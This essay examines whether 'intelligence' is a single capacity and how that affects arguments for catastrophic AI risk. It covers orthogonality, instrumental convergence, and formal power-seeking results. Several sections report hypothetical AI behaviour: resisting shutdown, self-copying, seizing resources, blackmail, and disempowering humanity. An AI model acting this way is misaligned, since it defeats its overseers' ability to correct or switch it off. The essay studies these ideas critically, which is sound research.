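# Is all intelligence the same? General intelligence and architecture in arguments about catastrophic AI risk

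## What "all intelligence is the same" could mean

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Nobody has built the machines they have in mind, so they must reason from a property that those machines will share with things people can already observe. They usually choose intelligence. They argue that the machines will surpass people in intelligence much as people surpass chimpanzees, and that certain dangers follow. Critics object that this treats intelligence as the same thing in a brain, a chess program and a machine of unknown design.

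The objection affects how we can predict what AI will do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists three ways to predict the behavior of a machine far more capable than any human. We might know what its designers want and trust their skill, know that they copied its mind from a human brain, or, knowing neither, reason from what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. Only the last method works without knowledge of the machine's design, so it depends on the assumption that capable minds of different designs have something in common. If they have little in common, the right answer to most questions about future AI is the one given in Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, that it depends on the exact design of the mind.

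### Who holds it

Arbital was a website where people worried about AI risk explained their ideas, so that reply comes from the side that critics accuse of lumping all intelligence together. The leading writers on that side do not appear to state the thesis in those words, and some deny it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), address the question on the book's website in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* They say that intelligence is not a simple scalar, meaning a quantity that a single number expresses, such as temperature. They grant that capabilities run into bottlenecks and that more intelligence does not always bring more power. They add that animal intelligence is not a scalar either, and that humans still outclass chimpanzees.

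Bostrom, too, starts from the variety of minds. He pictures all possible minds as points in a space, where humanity forms one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours because their brains have nearly the same structure. An artificial mind could lie far from that cluster.

"All intelligence is the same" is therefore a mostly hostile summary of what the risk argument seems to assume. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2023) says these debates implicitly assume that intelligence is a scalar, and that a system can have any amount of it. He objects that people ordinarily recognise several somewhat independent mental abilities. Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how people could make such an assumption without stating it. If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve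 goals, then an increase in intelligence is by definition an increase in every ability that serves a goal. Someone who has shown only that computers calculate better can then seem to have shown that they will do everything better. As a counterexample, Vinding points out that the cognitive work computers do grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed level or slowed a little.

Some people who take the risk seriously have similar doubts. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that truly general intelligences are the ones to worry about, but suggests that the concept may be too simple and that the forum's readers may overestimate how likely such systems are.

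### Four claims

Whether the risk argument needs the assumption is hard to say while "the same" stays vague. At least four claims go by that name.

- The single-scale claim: it is possible to rank minds of all kinds as more or less intelligent on one scale. People make a small version of this claim when they call a border collie cleverer than a hamster and a hamster cleverer than a goldfish.
- The common-mechanism claim: one underlying ability or process produces competence in many domains. Physical fitness works somewhat like this. The same heart and lungs serve a person who runs, swims and cycles, and someone with weak lungs will do badly at all of them.
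- The transfer claim: ability gained in one domain, or by one system, carries over to others. A Spanish speaker learns Italian faster than a Japanese speaker does, and a recipe that one cook has perfected also works in the kitchen next door.
- The shared-conduct claim: sufficiently capable agents pursue similar intermediate goals whatever their design. A baker and a burglar want different things from life, but both want money and good health.

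Any of these can hold without the others. A decathlon ranks athletes on one scale by adding up points from ten events, although throwing a discus and running 1,500 metres favour different builds. So there can be a single scale with no common mechanism behind it, a possibility that matters in the study of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for the largest share of differences in scores. Some psychologists infer that the factor reflects a single common cause. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats the long-standing criticism that one common cause could have produced the scores, but so could other arrangements of causes. Psychologists can still use the general factor as shorthand for the correlations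 without taking a view on what causes them.

A common mechanism does not guarantee that skill at one task transfers to another, or that systems can be ranked by intelligence. People use the same memory for telephone numbers and poems, but learning a thousand telephone numbers does not teach them any poetry. The same training procedure can produce one program that plays chess and another that reads X-rays, and there is no obvious sense in which one is more intelligent than the other.

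Two agents can behave alike without being the same in the other senses. A trade union and a hedge fund both protect their cash and their legal existence because neither can do much without them. An observer can predict this without ranking the two or finding any common machinery inside them. A high rank doesn't guarantee shared behaviour either. Of two pupils with identical top marks, one may become a banker and the other a hermit who gives everything away.

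### Models, architectures and data

Critics of the view that all intelligence is the same say that what a system can do depends on its design and its training, two separate things that people often confuse. For instance, a commenter on the LessWrong post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* suggests that humans show a general factor of intelligence largely because they all have roughly the same architecture.

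Most of the AI systems now in the news are models, which are programs that use a very long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's parameters, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of them. They typically start out random, and a training procedure, rather than a person, repeatedly nudges them in whatever direction improves the output.

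The architecture is the design that determines which numbers the program multiplies and adds, in what order, and which parts of the input each step can use. In a transformer, the architecture behind most leading language models, the computation for each word can directly use every earlier word in the passage. A recurrent network, an older design, takes in one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. A small transformer and a huge one have the same architecture, because architecture doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

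Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word (or, more precisely, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text, its training data, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers then measure the result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing part of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

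Suppose a model cannot multiply long numbers. If its developers train the same architecture on more worked multiplications and the failure disappears, the ability depended on the data. If every model with that architecture fails on whatever data they try, while a model with another architecture succeeds on the same data, the ability depended on the architecture. To tell which, an experimenter has to change either the data or the architecture and hold the other fixed, along with size and training method. Comparisons between two companies' newest products almost never do this, because the products differ in all of these respects.

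### Narrow, general and superintelligent machines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished systems with a narrow range of cognitive capability from those that can solve problems more generally, and judged that essentially all systems then in use were narrow. That judgement is now dated, since a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems. But the International AI Safety Report calls the performance of leading systems "jagged", because they still fail at some tasks that look simple.

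Researchers have never agreed on what counts as "general" intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would apply to quite different machines. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. A program might be able to run a profitable company but fail Wozniak's test because it can't handle physical objects.

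The risk literature mostly concerns machines well past either mark. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good, a mathematician, expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it was not simply a warning. The explosion step uses only one of the abilities in the definition, skill at designing machines, and would work even if the machine had no feel for poetry.

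Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An earlier version of the definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields the system must cover. It excluded companies and the scientific community, which outperform individuals at some things but do much worse at others. The definition requires breadth because, as Yorick Wilks (2019) points out, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. It leaves open how the system works, so either a digital computer or cultured brain tissue could qualify.

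Under definitions of this kind, the single-scale claim is less necessary than it looks. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of two tests, machine A scores 9 on each, and machine B scores 9 on the first and 2 on the second. Machine A beats the person however the tests are weighted, so we can call it superior without agreeing on a scale. Machine B wins by 11 to 10 if the tests count equally but loses by 15 to 13 if the second counts double. The choice of scale matters only for minds like B, and Bostrom's superintelligence is like A by definition. Whether real development will lead to anything like A depends a great deal on the common-mechanism and transfer claims. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends the expectation that AI will be like B, superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. It keeps the idea of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many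 environments, but denies that any non-arbitrary method reduces it to one number.

Another distinction is between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Getting to Boracay would be an instrumental goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is instrumental intelligence. He builds two theses on this definition. The orthogonality thesis holds that such skill can serve more or less any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis is the best-known form of the shared-conduct claim.

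### Realism and pluralism

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two broad outlooks in this dispute intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. They believe that one computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Pluralists deny all of this and hold that intelligence is a set of diverse capacities that no single measure captures.

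Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A pluralist concludes that no method of navigation is best everywhere. A realist answers that ants and people approximate solutions to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. The pluralist replies that this "problem" exists only in an outside analyst's description. It is hard to see what further fact about ants could settle the disagreement.

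Oldenburg and colleagues present the two views as ends of a continuum and say that most researchers hold theirs implicitly. Someone may believe in one universal process and still test each ability separately, for lack of a good universal test. The labels group claims that a person can accept or reject separately. Realism combines the common-mechanism claim with some version of the single-scale claim, and the paper also associates it with fear of superintelligent agents. Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear such agents as much as anyone does, reject the single-scale claim.

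Their most useful observation is that the two camps interpret the same scaling results differently. As developers enlarge a model and its training data, its prediction errors fall along a smooth, fairly predictable curve, and its scores on many benchmarks rise. Realists take the breadth of the improvement as a sign that models are converging on something universal. Pluralists attribute it to larger collections of text with more patterns to exploit, and to developers optimising for benchmarks they chose themselves.

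The paper's main example is looser than this suggests. It contrasts Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who in 2023 called the language model GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI, with Melanie Mitchell, who warned that apparent first steps towards general intelligence may not lead to it. Mitchell published in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out, so they were not looking at the same evidence.

The paper's other example, a dispute over "emergent" abilities, fits better. Some researchers reported that skills such as arithmetic appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, and others replied that the marking scheme creates the jump. Suppose a test has five-digit answers and gives no credit for partly correct ones. If a model's chance of getting each digit right climbs from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, its score goes from about 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady progress looks sudden.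 Researchers can settle that part of the dispute by marking the same answers again digit by digit, but they won't learn from this whether the model's arithmetic is the same ability as a person's.

The scaling curve doesn't show which camp is right either, because both camps would expect a model trained on text about everything to get better at nearly everything. They would expect different results from a model trained in one domain and tested in another.

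## How the orthogonality and convergence arguments treat intelligence

The best-known arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous are neutral between realists and pluralists, because they contain almost no claims about how intelligence works. They concern what an agent would do if it were good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that certain "drives", tendencies a system will have unless its designers deliberately counteract them, will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". In his view, such systems will try to improve themselves, keep their goals from changing, protect themselves and acquire resources.

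Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published talk about the paper, he predicted that the robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not play chess while off, and that it would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He said he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers had built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by mutation and selection).

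He also made a stronger claim, that almost all sufficiently powerful systems will converge on one architecture. By this he meant the organisation of a perfectly rational economic agent, not something like a transformer. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a place it prefers. After three moves it is back where it began and $30 poorer. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can rule out losses of this kind only by acting as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Business rivals and natural selection create pressure to remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine that can rewrite itself will look for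 all of its inconsistencies and remove every one that it can remove without using too many resources.

If he is right, minds that start out different end up alike. Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument does not depend on this. Bostrom points out that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses every bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though people with all sorts of aims do so.

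### Goals that vary and conduct that converges

Bostrom pictures the orthogonality thesis as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows minor exceptions, since a very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is plausible because methods for working out how to reach a goal depend little on what the goal is. For example, a route planner uses the same calculation to find the fastest way to a hospital or to a casino.

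The orthogonality thesis also depends on defining intelligence as instrumental skill. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that such a man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. People often mean more than this by "intelligence", and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the risk argument switches between two meanings of the word.

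The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal can lead to them. For example, a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips can always use spare resources to count them again, because there is some small chance that it miscounted. It will therefore always have a reason to get more resources if it can do so without giving anything up and has nothing better to do.

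Goals can vary almost without limit while conduct converges, because the variation is in final goals and the convergence is in intermediate ones. Passengers who leave the same town for Lisbon, Oslo and Kraków have different destinations, but most of them go to the same airport. Someone who knows nothing about their plans can predict the airport but not the city.

Such predictions are rough. Bostrom warns that a superintelligent agent could pursue resources in ways nobody has thought of, and he lists cases in which the usual reasons for self-preservation, greater intelligence or expansion are weaker. Software that can duplicate itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence of its own. An agent among equally powerful competitors may find that expansion takes too many resources. His most dramatic predictions, such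 as the colonisation of space in every direction, concern an agent with no serious rivals.

Neither thesis mentions what the agent is made of, but "any design" covers fewer machines than it seems to. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its programmers defined. More computing power lets the program search that space more thoroughly, but no move in chess prevents the program from being unplugged. This is correct about chess programs, since Stockfish, one of the strongest, plays far better than any human and has no representation of its power supply.

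Omohundro, however, defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to accomplish a goal. His claim therefore covers any design that has goals about the outside world and a model of that world good enough to include the machine itself. Hardly any system met that condition in 2008. Developers now build language-model agents that read an instruction, plan how to carry it out and do so on a real computer, so the condition excludes far fewer systems than it did.

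The agent must also be competent in the right areas. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, which is nearly true by his definition of intelligence. But a system that was excellent at chemistry and very bad at predicting people might never work out that its operators meant to switch it off. Bostrom allows that a superintelligent agent could fall short of full instrumental rationality in some domains. Convergence depends on a few particular skills, including some understanding of people and of the agent's own situation, and doesn't require that all minds can be placed on a single scale.

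### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine on the If Anyone Builds It page *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but each converts some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, they count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, and they divide that work into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). The stock market predicts share prices and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, although their insides don't resemble each other or a brain.

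This definition does not assume a common mechanism, although some critics attribute that assumption to Yudkowsky and Soares. But because it leaves the mechanism open, the definition is not very informative. Someone who knows only that a thing is an engine can expect it to produce motion, but doesn't know whether it needs petrol or how it will break down. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments to reach conclusions about how intelligent machines would behave, and they offer different ones for prediction and for steering.

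They argue that good minds converge in their predictions, because there is only one reality to predict and an objective way to score predictions. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance of a blue sky, and its trainers score it by the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports 80% for blue and 20% for anything else, its average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The page gives 0.64, which omits the second term.) If it reports 100% for blue, it scores 1 in eight cases out of ten and 0 in the other two, an average of 0.80, so this scoring rule trains the program to exaggerate.

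Scoring the program by the natural logarithm of the probability removes the problem. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the best possible score is 0, and the program's goal is to keep its score as close to 0 as possible.

| Reported chance of blue (true belief: 80%) | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
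| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The honest report is now the best one, whatever the program believes. A program that believes p and reports q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. Some other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithmic rule also has the advantage that the total score doesn't depend on how the examiner divides up the questions. If a program gives a blue sky a probability of 0.8, and dry ground a probability of 0.5 given a blue sky, it gives the combination 0.4, and ln 0.4 equals ln 0.8 + ln 0.5. Developers use the logarithmic rule to train language models to predict the next word.

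Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that two minds with the same information will tend towards the same predictions as they improve. This is a fairly modest kind of sameness, since an old almanac and a modern astronomer's equations may give the same time for tomorrow's sunrise without containing the same calculation. The logarithmic rule also ranks predictors only on a given set of questions, and a different mix of questions can change which one ranks first.

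Steering differs from prediction because it depends on which outcome an agent is pursuing. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a version of the result that Omohundro used. Under this theorem, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. Observations can correct the probabilities, but nothing corrects the utility function. They sum this up as "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Developers can often fix a mistaken prediction by adding data and computing power, but this will not move a machine's goals towards the ones they intended.

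The slogan is too broad, and a footnote on the page narrows it. Much of the skill in steering may be common to all agents, with only the destination free to vary, since an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers cannot avoid the problem by building a machine that only predicts. To predict the physical world well, a machine may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change its plan, which already involves steering.

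### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for convergence informally, and others have since tried to prove it mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, models an agent that distributes resources among separate regions of its world. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), contains the best-known result. It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

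Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent can get from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with only one possible future has a power of 1/2. A choice between two permanent futures raises this to 2/3, and a choice among three raises it to 3/4. In this sense, an agent seeks power when it moves towards states that leave it more options.

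In a simple example, a robot can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be distributed among the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so the best policy is to stay on in three quarters of cases. With 99 rooms, the figure would be 99%. The theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated worlds. Under certain conditions, if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many permutations of the rewards favour the action with more futures.

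The proof uses no facts about how the agent computes anything. Critics had suggested that fears of power-seeking come from imagining machines as people, and Turner and colleagues answer that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment. They can leave out the machine's design because they make the strong assumption that its policy is exactly optimal. They also assume that its goals take the form of rewards for states of the world. Two optimal agents with the same rewards do equally well by definition, however different they are inside. Real machines fall short of the optimum in ways that depend on their design and training. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession about prediction, that the ways of failing are more varied than the ways of succeeding.

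Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly addresses it. The paper's result covers any procedure that is "retargetable" over outcomes, which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect it from one outcome to another. An agent doesn't have to be optimal to qualify. It can qualify if it chooses better outcomes more often than worse ones.

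The three quarters in the robot example is the share of reward permutations that make the robot stay on, not the probability that an actual robot will refuse to shut down. If the designers succeed in giving shutdown the reward of 4, their robot shuts down, and the theorem still holds because 18 of the 24 permutations of its rewards would have made it stay on. Using the share as a forecast requires the further assumption that the designers were about equally likely to end up with any of the permutations.

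### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that the usual statements of convergence conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they will probably pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

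Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So someone can find a thing useful without pursuing it by every available means. People who do pursue money seldom rob banks, and very few of them seek control of the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find that unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

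People often try to close the gap by saying that machines will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from the ones people want them to have. Thorstad replies that this term is too broad, since a machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned. The catastrophic conclusion requires a machine that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or one that values something else so much that the harm to humanity doesn't change its decision.

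Thorstad also doubts that the power-seeking theorem closes the gap. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want more of it for a harmless goal such as saving the whales. He then constructs a case in which the counting favours shutdown. Suppose engineers replace the robot's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of ten harmless states where the robot can count sheep in different ways but never leave. Ten of the thirteen final outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the highest reward falls there in 10/13 of all permutations, about 77%.

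If the number of states is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make machines safe by adding pointless states. If a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force. A defender could reply that the rooms differ in ways that matter to many goals, while varieties of sheep-counting do not. This seems right, but it assumes something about which differences agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

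The best available reply, Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), accepts some of this and answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with a more general model. In the model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in some outcome. It maximises expected utility, and nobody knows which outcomes it prefers. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every gamble the other does and some additional ones. These extra options can't lower the agent's expected utility. Survival usually gives the agent more options, because by doing nothing it can generally bring about whatever would have happened without it. So does free information, because the agent can ignore it.

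But most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such choices can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. Option A lets it rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers A, because A rules out the dreaded outcome and B leaves it a 1/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither option simply gives more power than the other, so power has no single scale here, much as pluralists say intelligence has none.

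The exception is power that is absolute or close to it. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have close to the best possible options for any set of preferences. Tarsney concludes that most agents able to gain such power would be tempted to do so, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had very serious drawbacks. In a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest has no hope of near-absolute power, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. Tarsney's reply therefore supports Thorstad's third claim only for machines that have a real chance of dominating everyone else.

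Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power, as Thorstad is to robbing banks. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents may still tend to seek power on balance. The main disagreement is that Thorstad denies we will know so little about a machine that people have trained. He says he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her, and he finds it implausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the values he places on the two acts. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to commit a crime. Tarsney sets out to defend only one premise of the argument for catastrophe, and says it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI systems.

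### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Similarly, a four-digit PIN can be any of 10,000 numbers, but people choose some, such as birthdays, more often than others. In a footnote, Bostrom says the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or a humane one. He also makes a guess that may be right but doesn't follow from the thesis: a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare.

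Some objections to orthogonality concern what is possible. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an intelligent machine could have good reasons to change its own final goals. Suppose Alice's cooperation is worth 10 to a machine, and it promises her a reward that it would lose 3 by giving. Alice foresees that the machine will gain nothing by keeping its promise once she has cooperated, so she refuses and it gets 0. If it visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise means a loss of 5, she can trust it, and by its old standards it ends up with 7. For this to work, the machine must care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom had both listed exceptions of this kind. Miller and colleagues add that more and less intelligent machines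 would make different changes, which would link goals to intelligence.

How much a machine would change its goals depends on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect a machine with a few strong rivals to make some changes, and machines in ruthless competition to end up with nearly the same goals, shaped for survival. If so, minds under competition would become more alike than Bostrom's thesis suggests. They accept orthogonality in full for a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around, the case that people who fear a takeover worry about most. Their examples count only against a strong version of the thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, and not against a weak version, that almost any pairing is compatible in some environment.

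Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes a more radical objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). In living things, knowledge and values evolved together. Animals' senses already pick out food and danger, so animals do not first form a neutral picture of their surroundings and then decide what matters in it. Heylighen argues that every intelligent system needs such a filter. With about 30 possible moves per turn, a 60-turn chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, and the real world offers far more possibilities. No computer could examine them all, a difficulty he calls the frame problem. A machine that judged every possible step by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish its calculations.

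This conclusion doesn't follow. Stockfish has a single goal, and it avoids examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences by estimating which positions are promising. Those estimates serve only to win at chess. If programmers can fit a filter to that goal, there is no obvious reason why they couldn't fit one to others. An agent does need some sense of what is relevant, but relevance depends on its goal, which need not be humane.

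Heylighen is more persuasive about language models, which absorb knowledge and values from the same human writing. When a user asks for a design for a paperclip factory, the model produces a plausible continuation of the request, and using people as raw material is not plausible. This argument concerns what one training method makes likely, so Bostrom could accept it without giving up his thesis. Human writing also contains plenty of blackmail, and Heylighen acknowledges that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material with which to blackmail the user's boss. He relies on further training to prevent this.

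Thorstad, too, expects models trained on enormous amounts of text to misunderstand their goals less badly than simpler systems do. In one experiment he cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a language model would make this mistake. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is good evidence that the model can recognise what people would condemn, but weaker evidence about what it would do during a long task, which experiments can test more directly. Any protection that human writing provides would not extend to a machine that learned entirely by trial and error, as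 the chess program AlphaZero did.

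## The case for one general intelligence

The convergence argument covers only machines that are competent in several areas at once, so anyone who fears such machines needs a separate reason to expect them. The usual reason combines the common-mechanism and transfer claims. According to these claims, whatever makes a mind good at learning chemistry also makes it good at learning psychology, so the two abilities will tend to develop together.

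### Falcons and whales

The main evidence for this is the human species. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, on the If Anyone Builds It page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Natural selection can't have prepared people for either, because their ancestors never flew or visited the deep ocean, and probably never faced an engineering problem much harder than making a spear.

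Natural selection for an old set of tasks produced a human brain that could also manage very different new ones. If every ability needed its own machinery, this would be a remarkable coincidence. The argument compares people with chimpanzees rather than clever people with less clever ones, so it doesn't depend on IQ tests or on what causes the general factor. A pluralist can easily explain why one pupil is better at French than at geometry, but it is harder to explain why humans are better at submarine design, French and geometry than every other primate.

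The argument works equally well if the human advantage comes from several things, such as language, a large memory and a habit of imitation, so it doesn't show that there is a single ingredient. It also concerns only one species, so it shows that at least one broadly useful way of thinking exists, but other capable minds might use a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people's generality is limited, since no amount of practice lets a person play chess as well as the best programs.

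### From Deep Blue to chatbots

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. Legg and Hutter (2007) observed in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers intervened. By contrast, variants of the method behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, which later mastered the board game Go, also broke records in chess and learned to play Atari video games. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that some methods are much more general than others. Engineers might instead have needed a new method for every game.

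However, only the learning procedure became more widely applicable. A copy of AlphaZero trained on Go cannot play chess, and its engineers have to train a new network from scratch. These programs therefore support the common-mechanism claim but provide almost no evidence for the transfer claim. The games also have a lot in common, including a definite score and unlimited opportunities to practise.

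Chatbots go further, because a single trained model can write poetry and software and do mathematics. Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed in August 2025, on the If Anyone Builds It page *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, that GPT-5 reasoned less generally than a human child and compensated by memorising many more shallow patterns. They did not know what would close the gap. A larger model might be enough, since a human brain looks broadly like a chimpanzee's but is three to four times the size. It might instead take one new algorithm, or four, or the architecture might be too shallow. So two of the best-known believers in general intelligence think a system's architecture may determine whether it can be generally intelligent.

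### Routes and maps

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two people who have moved to a new town to explain what it would mean for one mind to learn more deeply than another. Alice memorises the route from her house to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps help design the streets of another town.

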